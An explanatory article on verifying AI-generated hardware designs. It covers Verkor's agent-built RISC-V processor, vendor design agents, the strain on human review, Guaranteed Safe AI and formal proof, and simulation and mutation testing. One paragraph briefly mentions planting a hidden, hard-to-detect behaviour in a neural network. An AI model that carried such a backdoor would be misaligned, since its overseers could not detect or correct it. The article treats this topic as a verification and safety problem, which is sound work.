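# Checking AI-generated engineering designs by physical simulation and formal proof

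## How a chip is designed, and what AI agents now do

Engineers check a design before building it by simulating how it will behave. For digital circuits, they can often also prove mathematically that the design meets a stated requirement. Both practices are decades old, but AI systems now write circuit logic, lay out chips, and shape antennas and mechanical parts. The checks matter in a new way because these designs can arrive faster than people can review them, and some take forms that people cannot interpret.

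Chips have the most developed checks of any of these products. A digital chip is a huge network of logic gates. Each gate is a few transistors that compute something simple, such as "output 1 if both inputs are 1". Registers, small memory cells between groups of gates, take in a new value whenever a shared clock signal ticks. Engineers describe the network in code, and software turns the code first into gates and then into a drawing of the shapes that a factory will print in silicon and metal. These programs are called electronic design automation (EDA) tools. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) lists Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens EDA as the three dominant sellers.

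In March 2026 a startup named Verkor reported that its AI agent, Design Conductor, had gone from requirements to finished layout by itself. An agent here is a program that uses a language model to write files, run tools, read the results and choose its next step. Design Conductor produced VerCore, a small processor for RISC-V, an openly published instruction set. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) report in *Design Conductor* that the run took 12 hours.

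### One run, from requirements to layout

Every chip starts from a specification, which states what the design must do and the limits it must respect. Verkor's was 219 words long. It required a processor that handles 32-bit integer instructions plus multiplication and uses a five-stage pipeline, in which the hardware splits each instruction into five steps and, like an assembly line, works on several instructions at once. It also set targets of a 1.6 GHz clock rate and no more than 1.5 clock cycles per instruction on average. The agent's overall goal was to get the highest score it could on CoreMark, a standard benchmark for small processors.

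The document also named the tools. OpenROAD is an open-source package that turns circuit code into a layout. Spike simulates the RISC-V instruction set. Given a program, it works out what each instruction should do to the processor's registers and memory, without simulating the circuit. Engineers call this a reference model, a trusted description of correct behaviour that they can compare a design against.

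The agent first wrote a design proposal, which a subagent (a second session of the same system) reviewed. For the multiplier, the subagent traced seven scenarios cycle by cycle in text, listed two major concerns and three minor ones, and approved the design "with minor concerns". This step used nothing outside the agent, and it is hard to tell how reliable the approval was.

The agent then wrote the RTL (register-transfer level), code that describes how a digital circuit moves and transforms data in each clock cycle. Engineers usually write it in Verilog or SystemVerilog, and Design Conductor used Verilog. For each module of the processor, the agent also wrote a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to the simulated design and checks its outputs. It did not move on until the module passed. A testbench can only catch errors its author thought to look for, and here the same agent wrote both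 the module and its testbench.

The comparison with Spike was a harder test. The agent ran the same program on the simulated circuit and in Spike, then compared register contents and memory traffic. Early in one program, Spike wrote a value to register x2, but the circuit wrote a different value to register x5. The agent converted its recording of the circuit's signals into a table, wrote a Python script to search it, and traced the fault to a jump.

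A pipelined processor fetches the next few instructions before it has finished working out the current one. If the current one is a jump to another part of the program, the processor must discard the instructions it fetched in the meantime. VerCore failed to do this when a jump at address 2008 sent the program to address 2020 (the numbers are hexadecimal). The instruction at 200c, which the program should have skipped, ran anyway and left its result in x5. The design proposal that Krishna and colleagues print requires the discard, but the agent kept revising that document and may have added the requirement after the bug appeared. Only a comparison with an outside model of the instruction set revealed the bug. The agent repeated the comparison on many test programs, including MD5, a checksum algorithm, and finally CoreMark.

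Once every program matched, the agent worked on speed, which depends on the circuit's physical layout. Synthesis automatically translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Place and route then positions the gates on the chip and draws the wires. From this layout, a tool can estimate how long signals take to travel. At 1.6 GHz, a clock cycle lasts 625 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). In that time, a signal leaving one register has to pass through every gate on its path and settle at the next register. The slowest path, called the critical path, sets the clock rate for the whole circuit.

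The language model was poor at identifying critical paths. In one case it predicted that fewer dependent lines of code would mean a shorter path. That is a natural mistake for a system trained mostly on software, where lines run one after another. Verilog describes pieces of hardware that all operate at the same time, and a single line can describe a slow multiplier while ten others only name wires. The timing report, which gives the calculated delay of real paths through the gates, corrected the error. The agent's early versions of forwarding, the circuitry that passes a result straight to a later instruction that needs it, made the critical path too long, and the agent detected this only after the timing results came in. Another time, it missed its timing target and began to rebuild the pipeline with more stages, although a simpler explanation was available.

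The agent can also use reports like these to choose between designs by trying each one. It built two versions of VerCore, one that loses one clock cycle whenever the program branches and one that loses two, and took both through to layout. It found that the one-cycle version performed better overall, despite the extra logic on its critical path.

Neither Spike nor the timing reports could detect another weakness. When the requirements did not limit cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a processor that handled branches and forwarding much less efficiently. Such a processor still computes the right answers, so it agrees with Spike, and idle cycles do not lengthen any signal path, so the timing report shows no problem. At 1.48 GHz, however, a processor completes about 990 million instructions a second at 1.5 cycles per instruction and only 740 million at 2. CoreMark would have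 shown the difference, but the requirements set no target score. When the limit was included, the agent added a cycle counter to its testbench, measured the cycles per instruction and met the limit. No tool had supplied the limit, so a person had to know to include it. Krishna and colleagues conclude that such a specification has to be "extremely deliberate, tight, and verifiable/measurable".

The run ended with a file in GDSII, the format that describes a finished chip layout to a factory. VerCore reached a clock rate of 1.48 GHz, 7.5% below the 1.6 GHz requested. The developers correctly write that the design meets timing at 1.48 GHz, but whether a design passes a timing check depends on the clock rate used for the check. VerCore's CoreMark score was 3,261, which the developers put in the range of a low-end Intel laptop processor from around 2011.

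A team planning to manufacture the chip would have two steps left, sign-off and tape-out. Sign-off is the final set of checks that a layout must pass, including checks on timing, power, wear and the factory's drawing rules. Tape-out is the release of the finished layout for manufacture.

### How far to trust the result

All of this comes from Verkor, which sells the agent and keeps its internal design secret. Verkor stopped the run after a set amount of computation, so the figures describe the agent's progress up to that point. The paper's title calls the processor "Linux-capable", but the developers do not report trying to start Linux on it.

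A factory also could not use the layout, because VerCore is built on ASAP7, a process kit (the file of dimensions, gate designs and delays that layout tools need) that academics made to resemble a 7-nanometre production line. Design tools treat it like any other kit, which makes it good for research. But no factory has to match its figures, and the 1.48 GHz was calculated for a hypothetical process. Nobody has manufactured VerCore, according to daily.dev's *How agentic AI chip design built a full RISC-V core*, a summary of an article in IEEE Spectrum. In the same summary, Verkor's team estimates that a production-ready design would still need five to ten experts, and that the computation required grows faster than the complexity of the design. The developers are more optimistic about complexity in their paper, where they say that code bases of millions of lines posed no particular problem.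 They also mention a test on a much more complicated processor with a 13-stage pipeline, but don't give detailed results.

A separate attempt suggests that AI agents can do this kind of work, and at surprisingly low cost. Hsu, in *From Natural Language to a 1.55GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*, used publicly available Claude models on one workstation to build a similar five-stage processor without the multiplier. On ASAP7, it met a target of about 1.5 GHz on the first try. Hsu reports that four runs, including one for a simpler processor that served as the reference for the rest, took about two and a half hours and $9.80 in model usage. He also simulated the gate-level netlist after layout, which Verkor does not report doing, and it passed the same 40 standard test programs as the RTL. He cautions that he made each run only once, that the clock rates would change on a real factory process, and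 that agreement on 40 programs does not prove that the netlist and the RTL behave identically. The "1.55GHz" in the title is the tool's figure for the fastest clock that one layout could have supported, in a run that missed its own, tighter target.

One person could do this for the price of a lunch, which may reflect how easy the task is as well as how capable the AI is. The five-stage RISC processor is a textbook exercise, and many open implementations exist. Some people in the industry pointed out that the language models may have seen such processors in training. Verkor's developers acknowledge the objection but call it specious, and their next paper is partly an answer to it.

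*Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes a rebuilt agent that uses models released in April 2026. Its most ambitious product was VerTQ, a language-model accelerator built around TurboQuant, a method for compressing the working memory such models need. Google had announced TurboQuant only weeks earlier, and the developers knew of no existing TurboQuant hardware that the agent could have copied. The agent worked for about 80 hours from the research paper, an existing software version and a page of instructions. It fitted the design to an FPGA, a chip whose logic customers can configure after manufacture, at the requested clock speed of 125 MHz. The agent also produced an encryption core, a fast unit for adding floating-point numbers, and a network-switch feature that sums data from several machines as the data passes through the switch.

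Much of the checking again relied on outside references. The agent compared the encryption core with an established Python cryptography library on about 100,000 random inputs plus official test cases, and the adder with the numerical library NumPy on 918,000 inputs. VerTQ was harder to check because the agent had deliberately used lower-precision arithmetic than the software version, so small differences were bound to appear and it had to trace each one to its cause. Most were acceptable trade-offs between accuracy and cost, but one was a design bug, a formula for exponentials that was too inaccurate for some inputs. The full test of VerTQ used a context of 64 tokens instead of the 32,000 the developers wanted, because they lacked the simulation servers. They also report that human review has become the main bottleneck.

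Neither paper ends with a manufactured chip. Claims about AI's role are narrower for chips that have gone to the factory. OpenAI says that it and Broadcom took its Jalapeño accelerator from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and that its models sped up "parts of the design and optimization process". This is also the company's own account.

### The agents that Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens sell

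The big chip-design software companies use much the same arrangement as Verkor, in which a language model proposes a change and a tool engineers already used checks it. Cadence's agent, ChipStack, runs the company's logic simulator, Xcelium, and its proof tool, Jasper. Synopsys's AgentEngineer runs the company's own simulation and layout software, and Siemens's Fuse agent coordinates at least nine of Siemens's products, including Calibre for the final layout checks.

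Hertz (2026), in *Siemens Upgrades Its AI Agent to Enable Self-Verifying Agentic AI EDA Workflows*, explains that developers train language models to produce plausible output, which is only sometimes correct. A circuit simulator or timing analyser instead calculates the behaviour of an existing design and returns the same answer every time. These older engines do the verifying in Siemens's "self-verifying" agent. Hertz also warns that a timing tool takes the delay of each type of gate from a library file, and if one of those figures is wrong, the tool can pass a design that will fail once manufactured. In its release of 26 July, Siemens (2026) also offers agents that generate and check these library files, so AI now helps produce data that the timing tools use without checking.

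Agents vary in what they do on their own. In March, Synopsys (2026) showed a workflow that writes RTL from a specification, cleans it up with a tool that flags suspect code, writes testbenches for individual units, and then runs tests and revises until it meets its targets. In July, Synopsys (2026) followed with an agent that covers all of verification, from planning tests to searching for the cause of a failure. A day later, Synopsys (2026) announced an autonomous debugging workflow that runs on a Microsoft platform. In September, it presented Autopilot, a set of seven specialised agents. Downing (2026) reports in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* that Autopilot should reach general availability by the end of the year. Siemens (2026) announced a verification kit in February with separate agents for writing code, planning tests and debugging.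 Each customer can decide how far these agents may act alone.

Cadence and Synopsys rate this autonomy in levels, as is done for self-driving cars, while Siemens uses no numbers. At the Computex trade show on 1 June, Cadence (2026) announced "Level-5 autonomy" and the industry's "first fully autonomous" design engineer. A Cadence director told Tom's Hardware that the demonstration was "bounded Level 5 in one domain" and that most of the company's agents were at an advanced Level 4. Synopsys rated its March workflow Level 4 and has since claimed Level 5 for its longest-running agents, but insists that human engineers must always be in the loop. No common standard defines the levels, and it is more useful to ask which tool checks the output and who gives final approval. A Synopsys manager said that people still make the crucial approvals.

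Tom's Hardware collected the advertised speed-ups and found that every claim came from a vendor or a vendor's customer, so they need the same care. The main claims follow.

| Who claims it | Claim | What it refers to | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence, February | up to 10 times | front-end design and verification tasks | Cadence |
| Altera, February | about 10 times "in some areas" | verification effort | Altera, in Cadence's release |
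| Synopsys, March | 2 times, up to 5 in select cases | specification to checked RTL, usually four to six months of team effort | Synopsys |
| Cadence, June | over 40 times | one round of RTL validation at Nvidia, usually five weeks | not stated |
| Synopsys, 26 July | up to 50 times, with 20% more coverage | time to validated RTL, against a workflow without the agent | Synopsys |
| Synopsys, 27 July | 25% to 40% | time for a debugging cycle, early evaluations | Synopsys, with AMD evaluating |
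| Siemens, July | more than 10 times | measuring the gate library | Siemens |
| Fujitsu, September | 10% to 30% | productivity in writing RTL | Fujitsu, in Synopsys's release |

The rows measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the products. The largest numbers are also the vaguest. A footnote to "up to 50 times" says the comparison is with "traditional verification workflows", but Synopsys does not name the design or give the size of the team. Coverage is the share of a design's planned behaviours that the tests have exercised, and the release does not specify whether 20% more means twenty percentage points or a fifth more than before. Cadence's statement about Nvidia partly describes future use, since each engineer there "will use" the agents to run hundreds of simulations. Cadence planned to give early-access customers the Level-5 features in the second half of 2026. Fujitsu's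 figure, the smallest in the table, comes from a customer describing its own work. It is weak evidence that gains on everyday tasks are well below the headline figures.

The gains are also mostly in writing and testing RTL, early in the process. This work resembles programming, and the agent soon gets a clear pass or fail. In place and route, a single run of a layout tool can take days or weeks, so an agent that learns by trial and error gets few tries. The result is also a compromise between speed, power and area rather than a simple pass or fail. Few of the firms' claims about place and route include numbers.

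The chip industry now uses AI to check designs as well as to create them. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports a survey of 604 people in the industry, of whom 82.8% use AI in verification beyond the trial stage, but only 9.0% describe it as broadly integrated. They use it most for debugging, writing tests and analysing coverage.

### Why a late error costs so much

A software company can often fix a bug the same day by sending out an update, but a chip maker that finds a bug in a finished chip has already paid to manufacture it. Changing the chip's logic requires new masks, the plates that carry the pattern to print on each layer, at least for the layers the change affects. Krishna and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $30 million for one set of masks in N2, the 2-nanometre process of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Engineers can sometimes use software to work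 around a fault in the chip, usually with some loss of speed or features, but they cannot count on it.

A faulty chip also delays the product. OODA Loop's *OpenAI set to finalize first custom chip design this year*, which relays a Reuters report from 2025, says a typical tape-out costs tens of millions of dollars and the finished chip takes about six months to come back. If that chip does not work, the company has to find out why and repeat the tape-out. For a product with a market window of a year or two, the six-month delay may do more damage than the expense of new masks. If simulation catches the fault before tape-out, fixing it takes some engineering time and another run of the tools. The agent found and repaired VerCore's jump bug in simulation, within its 12 hours. In a manufactured processor, that bug would have broken almost any program.

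This explains why chip teams spend so much on checking. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* found that verification takes about half of project time and that most projects run late. Faults still get through. The industry measures this by first-silicon success, the share of projects whose first manufactured version is good enough to need no second attempt. Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* reports 32% for 2020, 24% for 2022 and 14% for 2024, and the Siemens study reports 5% for 2026.

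Siemens sells verification tools, so it has an interest in publicising the figure, which is based on engineers' own unaudited answers. Still, the share has fallen in each of the three surveys since 2020. The decline was under way well before the current AI agents existed, so they are not to blame for it, and a Siemens executive attributes it to the growing complexity of designs. Human teams have mature tools and set aside half their schedule for checking, yet most still fail to get a chip right the first time. A system that produces designs many times faster will send more of them to the same checks.

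## Why a reviewer needs checks that do not depend on reading the design

Engineers also check designs by reading them. A colleague goes through the RTL or the drawings, asks why the designer made each choice, and looks for mistakes. This works if the design is small enough to read, the reader has enough time, and a person can follow the reasons for the choices. AI-generated designs can fail any of these conditions. A company can split a large design among several reviewers, and it can hire more reviewers or slow down if designs arrive too quickly, but none of these steps helps if nobody can explain the design.

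### Three ways that reading fails

Chip size made review difficult long before AI agents. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (Zang, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that the largest chips have more than a hundred billion transistors, while design teams have grown only linearly. Reviewers can read the RTL, which is far shorter than the netlist, but what a line of RTL does depends on what the registers hold. Even VerCore, Verkor's small textbook processor, has 31 program-writable registers of 32 bits each, which can hold about 10^298 different combinations of values. A reader can follow a few of these cases and has to trust that the rest behave similarly. Zang and colleagues put verification at over 60% of the design cycle, somewhat more than the half that Siemens found in its survey.

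The best evidence on speed comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a mid-sized software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before accepting. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests, and there were 3.1 times as many as in early 2025, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

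The company closed the gap mostly with automated review. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. If the 89% refers to the same months as the baseline for volume, the number of changes that no person looked at rose about ninefold. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented also fell, from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but approved twice as many changes as before without commenting.

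Silent approvals may reflect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer because a machine gave it, but the data from He and colleagues can't separate this from other explanations. They cite earlier researchers' warnings that people come to rely too heavily on automation when they can't keep up with what they supervise. But a reviewer who approves silently may have deferred to the AI, been in a hurry, or read the change carefully and found nothing wrong. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to plant known errors and compare how many of them reviewers catch with and without seeing the machine's verdict. Some of the findings point away from automation bias. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those written with AI drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging.

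The code also didn't get visibly worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly, though He and colleagues caution that such measures miss many defects and outages, as well as code that becomes harder to maintain. The result is good news for the company but less reassuring for hardware, where an error that slips past review can require a new set of masks. Hardware reviewers may well face the same pressure as these programmers, but the percentages don't measure chip teams.

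Some designs have no explanation to read. A program that adjusts a shape or a set of numbers to improve a score keeps whatever works, without recording a reason for each part. Hardware examples include AI-shaped radio components, which a later section covers. In software, the usual example is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set by training. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, mention an extreme case, in which someone plants a hidden behaviour in a network and makes finding it as hard as guessing a secret key. Neither reading the numbers nor ordinary testing would reveal it. An odd-looking antenna is much easier to check, because engineers can calculate or measure its behaviour without knowing why it has that shape.

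### When checking is easier than designing

A reviewer who can't follow a design may still be able to check it, because recognising a right answer is often easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to identify.

Counterexamples are especially easy to check. The report of VerCore's jump bug included a specific program and the wrong result it produced, a value in register x5 that should not have been there. Anyone with the Verilog and the program could rerun it and see the same result, without trusting the agent that reported the bug or understanding the pipeline. That one run is enough to refute the claim that the processor executes every program correctly.

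No single run can establish the claim, however. An adder with two 32-bit inputs has 2^64 possible input pairs, about 18 billion billion, and a machine that tried a billion pairs every second would need about 585 years to finish. Verkor's agent tried 918,000 inputs on its floating-point adder, a small sample by comparison. Proof tools reason about groups of inputs instead of trying them one at a time, but they may run out of time or memory. In the worst case, checking a claim about all inputs can take as much work as finding the design, or more. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that some true claims of this kind have no short proof.

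If a short proof exists, an untrusted AI can do the long search for it, and a small trusted program can check each step. Dalrymple and colleagues note that such a checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code. People then have to understand the checker and the statement being proved, but not the proof or the design.

Physical systems have similar shortcuts. Suppose a motor controller halves the speed error, e, at every step. An engineer could simulate it from many starting points and watch the error shrink, but she could never cover them all. Instead, she can look at V = e². After one step, V becomes (e/2)² = e²/4, a quarter of what it was, whatever the starting error. Since this holds at every step, checking one step is enough to prove that the error approaches zero. Engineers call V a Lyapunov function. Finding one for a complicated system can be very hard. In *Safeguarded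 AI*, the plan for a British research programme she directs, Ammann proposes that AI do the searching. Checking a candidate usually takes much less work than finding one, although the check still has to cover every state the system can be in.

An unreliable agent can still produce a reliable design if other tools check its work. Zang and colleagues argue that the language model never decides whether a chip is ready, because its proposals have to pass the compiler, the timing tool and the layout rules. They are right about those checks, but the checks can't make up for a missing requirement. Verkor's agent, for example, produced slow processors because a requirement was missing.

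### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues turn this approach into a general proposal for AI safety, which they call Guaranteed Safe AI. It has three parts and does not require understanding how the AI works internally. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect their surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces evidence that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model. The strongest evidence is a proof, but a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure also counts.

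They argue that testing alone can't give this kind of assurance, and compare AI to early civil engineering. By the figures they cite, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

They also rank verifiers from Level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to Level 10, a proof short enough for people to read. Standardised tests are Level 2 and randomised tests are Level 3. Strong guarantees start at Level 8, where the verifier can quantify how much of the system's possible behaviour it has left uncovered. The 40 standard programs that Hsu ran on his processor and the 100,000 random inputs to Verkor's encryption core are useful checks, but they would rank only at about Level 2 and Level 3 respectively.

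Digital circuits suit the scheme unusually well. Their world model is simple because engineers build the hardware to fit it. The voltage on a wire is continuous and noisy, but the design treats it as a 0 or a 1 and reads it only at a clock tick, when it should have settled. As long as signals arrive on time and voltages stay within limits, which separate tools check, the engineer can ignore the physics and reason about logic. The specification is also unusually precise. The RISC-V documents define what each instruction does to the registers and memory, which leaves little doubt about whether an addition was correct. Proof tools for circuits have also been in commercial use for decades.

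A self-driving car is harder to check. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest writing a rulebook for it, modelling a set of driving scenarios, and having a monitor switch to a simpler backup system when the car meets a situation the scenarios don't cover. The scenarios have to include pedestrians, weather and other drivers, and some of the models of these have to be learned from data.

A chatbot that must never give harmful advice is an even harder case. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next, so the world model would have to cover a great deal of ordinary life. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to determine what a neural network believes. People also disagree about what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge these difficulties and add that an easily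 measured substitute for harm may stop matching actual harm once a capable system optimises for it.

### The objections

Critics of the proposal mostly accept that formal verification works but doubt it can deliver what its advocates promise for the physical world. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says he likes the technique but that many papers "substantially over-claim".

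The main objection to relying on proof is that a proof covers only a symbolic description of a system. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a proof tool on the logic that helped the Perseverance rover navigate during its landing on Mars. The proof could rule out certain errors in that logic, but it could not show that the rover would land safely, or even that no transistor would fail during the descent. Proof leaves much more uncovered for many of the harms that worry people most. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless would require a model of its effects on a human body. In 2022, a leading whole-cell simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately simplified bacterium. Even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough, as Dalrymple and colleagues concede, because whether the sequence is harmless also depends on facts about human cells that someone has to measure.

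One proposal is to include uncertainty in the world model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, then a property proved for n steps should hold in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. This guarantee can weaken quickly. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of error per step, the guaranteed probability falls to about 37% after a thousand steps. The value of ε also has to come from measurement or judgement, since the proof can't supply it.

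They also reply that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate models must be possible. This reply seems weaker, because the AI only needs to predict the results of its own plan, while a safety guarantee has to cover everything that might go wrong. An accurate model inside a neural network might also be of little use to a reviewer who can't read it.

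Their most convincing reply is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least puts those assumptions in writing, where others can challenge them. The assumptions may still be uncertain, but a reviewer can see which ones to check. They also point to narrower tasks that avoid the problem. For example, somebody can write a list of specific pathogens, so proving that a DNA synthesiser won't make anything on that list is far more realistic than proving that it won't make anything harmful.

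Most of these objections do not apply to circuits, but some do. Attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. In one attack, called Rowhammer, a program accesses rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. The attack works even though the logic is correct, because the assumption that a stored 1 stays a 1 is false. A customer can also check a proof about a netlist in minutes, but the proof does not show whether the factory built the circuit without defects or changes.

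### Where ARIA's programme stands

The largest test of these ideas in Britain is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder. Dalrymple launched the programme and remains its technical adviser. Ammann, his co-author on the 2024 proposal, has since taken over as director. The programme began in mid-2024 and should end in late 2027.

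The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for a rule that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. Ammann writes that international agreement on such a rule now looks less likely to come in time. AI has also advanced faster than the programme expected. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) said it had stopped a planned phase of machine-learning research because it expected AI to gain many of the intended abilities anyway. It redirected the £18 million set aside for that phase to open-source tools that AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs.

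ARIA also dropped a planned funding round for systems that control physical processes, and made cybersecurity its first priority. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight projects, sharing £22 million, that will test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* advertises a further call that offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team and has a cut-off of 31 October 2026. Chip design is in the programme's scope, since Ammann's list of possible applications includes checking RTL against a processor's specification.

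ARIA attributes these changes to the pace of AI and the urgency of cyber defence, and it hasn't given up on physical systems. Still, the programme has moved towards the problems where a specification is easiest to write, which are roughly the ones its critics said formal methods could handle. Formal methods have had some success with such problems. Ammann cites an earlier programme by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which formally verified software components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter that can carry a crew. Proofs on that scale took a great deal of human work, and the effort grew quickly with the size of the system. The eight projects are supposed to find out whether AI can change that.

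### Four questions to ask of any check

Ammann expects that if AI makes proofs easy to produce, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to examine carefully. The same applies to simulations and measurements. A reviewer who can't read the design can still ask what a check assumes, what it covers, who wrote its standard of correctness, and whether the designer could influence the result. The answers differ a good deal across three of the checks on VerCore.

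| Question | Subagent's review of the multiplier | Comparison with Spike | Timing report |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it assume? | The language model reasons correctly about the circuit | Spike follows the instruction set, and the simulator runs the Verilog correctly | The delay figures for the gates are right |
| What does it cover? | Seven scenarios, traced in text | The programs the agent ran | Signal paths in the layout, at a chosen clock rate |
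| Who wrote the standard of correctness? | The system that designed the multiplier | Spike's developers | The process kit's authors for the delays, Verkor for the target clock rate |
| Could the designer influence the result? | Yes, because designer and reviewer were sessions of the same system | Partly, because the agent ran the comparison itself | Partly, because the agent ran the tool itself |

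## Simulating the logic with test programs

Design Conductor's testbenches and its comparison with Spike both ran in a logic simulator, a program that calculates how a circuit would respond to given inputs. Simulation is usually the first check on new RTL. Researchers also use it to score AI-written RTL, so a published pass rate is only as reliable as the test programs used to measure it.

### One simulation, tick by tick

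A very small circuit is enough to show the procedure. It receives an 8-bit number (0 to 255) at each clock tick and remembers the largest one since the last reset. Its RTL comes down to two lines of Verilog:

```
if (reset)          max <= 0;
else if (in > max)  max <= in;
```

The first line clears the register max when the reset signal is on. Otherwise, the second line stores the new input if it is larger than the number already in max.

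A testbench can have two parts, which *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (Xu, Li and Schlichtmann, 2026) calls the driver and the checker. The driver supplies the inputs. The checker uses a reference model to work out the expected outputs and compares the circuit's outputs with them. For a circuit that tracks its largest input so far, the reference model can be one line of Python that takes the larger of the old maximum and the new input.

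The driver turns reset on for one tick, and max becomes 0. It then turns reset off and sets the input to 3. Between ticks, the simulator evaluates the logic. Since 3 is larger than 0, the register's next value is 3, and max takes that value at the tick. In a larger circuit, every register on the same clock would update at that moment, and the simulator would then re-evaluate the logic that depends on them. The checker compares max with the reference model's output, which is also 3. The next input is 7, which replaces 3 in both the circuit and the model. The last is 5, and both stay at 7. The testbench has found no mismatches, so it reports a pass.

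This pass means the circuit gave the expected outputs for three inputs in one particular order. It doesn't show what happens if 200 follows 7, or if reset comes on halfway through. It also assumes that the Python line is right. RTL simulation normally ignores the delays of real gates, so the test also assumes that signals settle before each tick.

### Why rare faults escape

Simulation can only sample a circuit's behaviour. Testing all 2^64 input pairs of a 32-bit adder would take about 585,000 years at a million tests a second.

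If a fault affects a fraction p of all inputs, n random tests have a probability of 1 − (1 − p)^n of revealing it. If it affects one input in a billion, 100 million random tests have about a 10% chance of finding it, and an engineer would need about three billion for a 95% chance. The 918,000 inputs that Verkor's agent tried on its floating-point adder would have had about a 0.1% chance, assuming they were random. Faults this rare still matter in a finished chip because VerCore, for example, would execute about 990 million instructions a second and could encounter one within seconds of use.

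Engineers therefore rarely rely on purely random numbers. Suppose a mistake makes the adder lose a carry, but only when the carry starts in the lowest bit and travels all the way to the highest. Two random inputs trigger this fault only if both lowest bits are 1, a chance of 1 in 4, and each of the 30 positions in between has a 1 in exactly one of the two numbers, a chance of 1 in 2 each time. This happens about once in 4.3 billion pairs. An engineer who suspects such a fault can try 2,147,483,647 + 1 and find it at once. A case that somebody chose for a reason, like this one, is called a directed test, and directed tests rarely find faults that nobody thought of.

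In constrained random testing, a program picks inputs at random but follows rules set by an engineer. Some rules keep the inputs legal, such as by producing only instructions that exist. Others make awkward values more common. If half of the adder's operands come from a short list of 0, 1 and 2,147,483,647, the pair that exposes the carry fault turns up about once in 18 tests. An engineer who suspects that extreme values cause trouble can write this rule without having thought of that pair.

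Nobody can work out the expected results of millions of random tests by hand, so the testbench needs a reference model. For a processor, this can be an instruction-set simulator such as Spike, with a generator writing the random programs. Comparing the processor's results with Spike's can't reveal a bug that none of the programs trigger. VerCore's jump bug showed up because the instruction that should have been skipped wrote to a register. If that instruction had done nothing, the same jump would have caused no mismatch.

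### What coverage measures

After running millions of random tests, an engineer needs to know which parts of the design the tests reached. Simulators record this as coverage, which comes in several kinds.

Line coverage is the share of RTL lines that ran at least once. In the small circuit, one reset and the inputs 3, 7 and 5 run both lines, so line coverage is 100%. Toggle coverage is the share of individual signal bits that switched both from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0. It is low for the same inputs because 3, 7 and 5 use only the lowest three bits, and the other five never change. A fault in the top bit would go unnoticed, but the engineer could tell from the low toggle coverage that the test might miss such faults.

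Functional coverage requires more judgement. Engineers list situations that the tests should include, such as the same number arriving twice, the input 255, or a reset after a high value. The simulator then counts how many of them occurred. If engineers leave a situation off the list, failing to test it doesn't lower the score.

All three measure what happened inside the circuit, whether or not anything checked the result. If somebody deleted the comparison with the reference model, the same inputs would produce the same coverage, but the testbench would pass any circuit.

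### Planting faults to test the testbench

Mutation testing measures how well a testbench detects faults, which coverage does not. An engineer makes copies of a design believed to be correct, puts one small fault in each copy, and runs the testbench on all of these "mutants". If the testbench fails a mutant, it has detected the fault. Otherwise, it would probably also miss a designer's mistake of the same kind.

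The table shows three testbenches and four mutants of the small circuit. Each testbench starts with a reset and reaches 100% line coverage on the correct circuit.

| Planted fault | Inputs 3, 7, 5, then another reset; checks max only after resets | Inputs 3, 5, 7; checks max at every tick | Inputs 3, 7, 5; checks max at every tick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores the input if it is smaller than max | missed | detected | detected |
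| Stores every input | missed | missed | detected |
| Reset sets max to 1 | detected | detected | detected |
| Stores the input if it is larger than or equal to max | missed | missed | missed |

The first mutant inverts the comparison. No input can be smaller than 0, so max stays at 0 after a reset. The first testbench still passes this mutant because it checks max only when 0 is the right answer. The second testbench checks max on every tick but uses only rising numbers, so it would also pass a circuit that keeps the latest number instead of the largest. The first testbench has higher coverage because it exercises both outcomes of the comparison and the second exercises only one, yet the second detects more faults.

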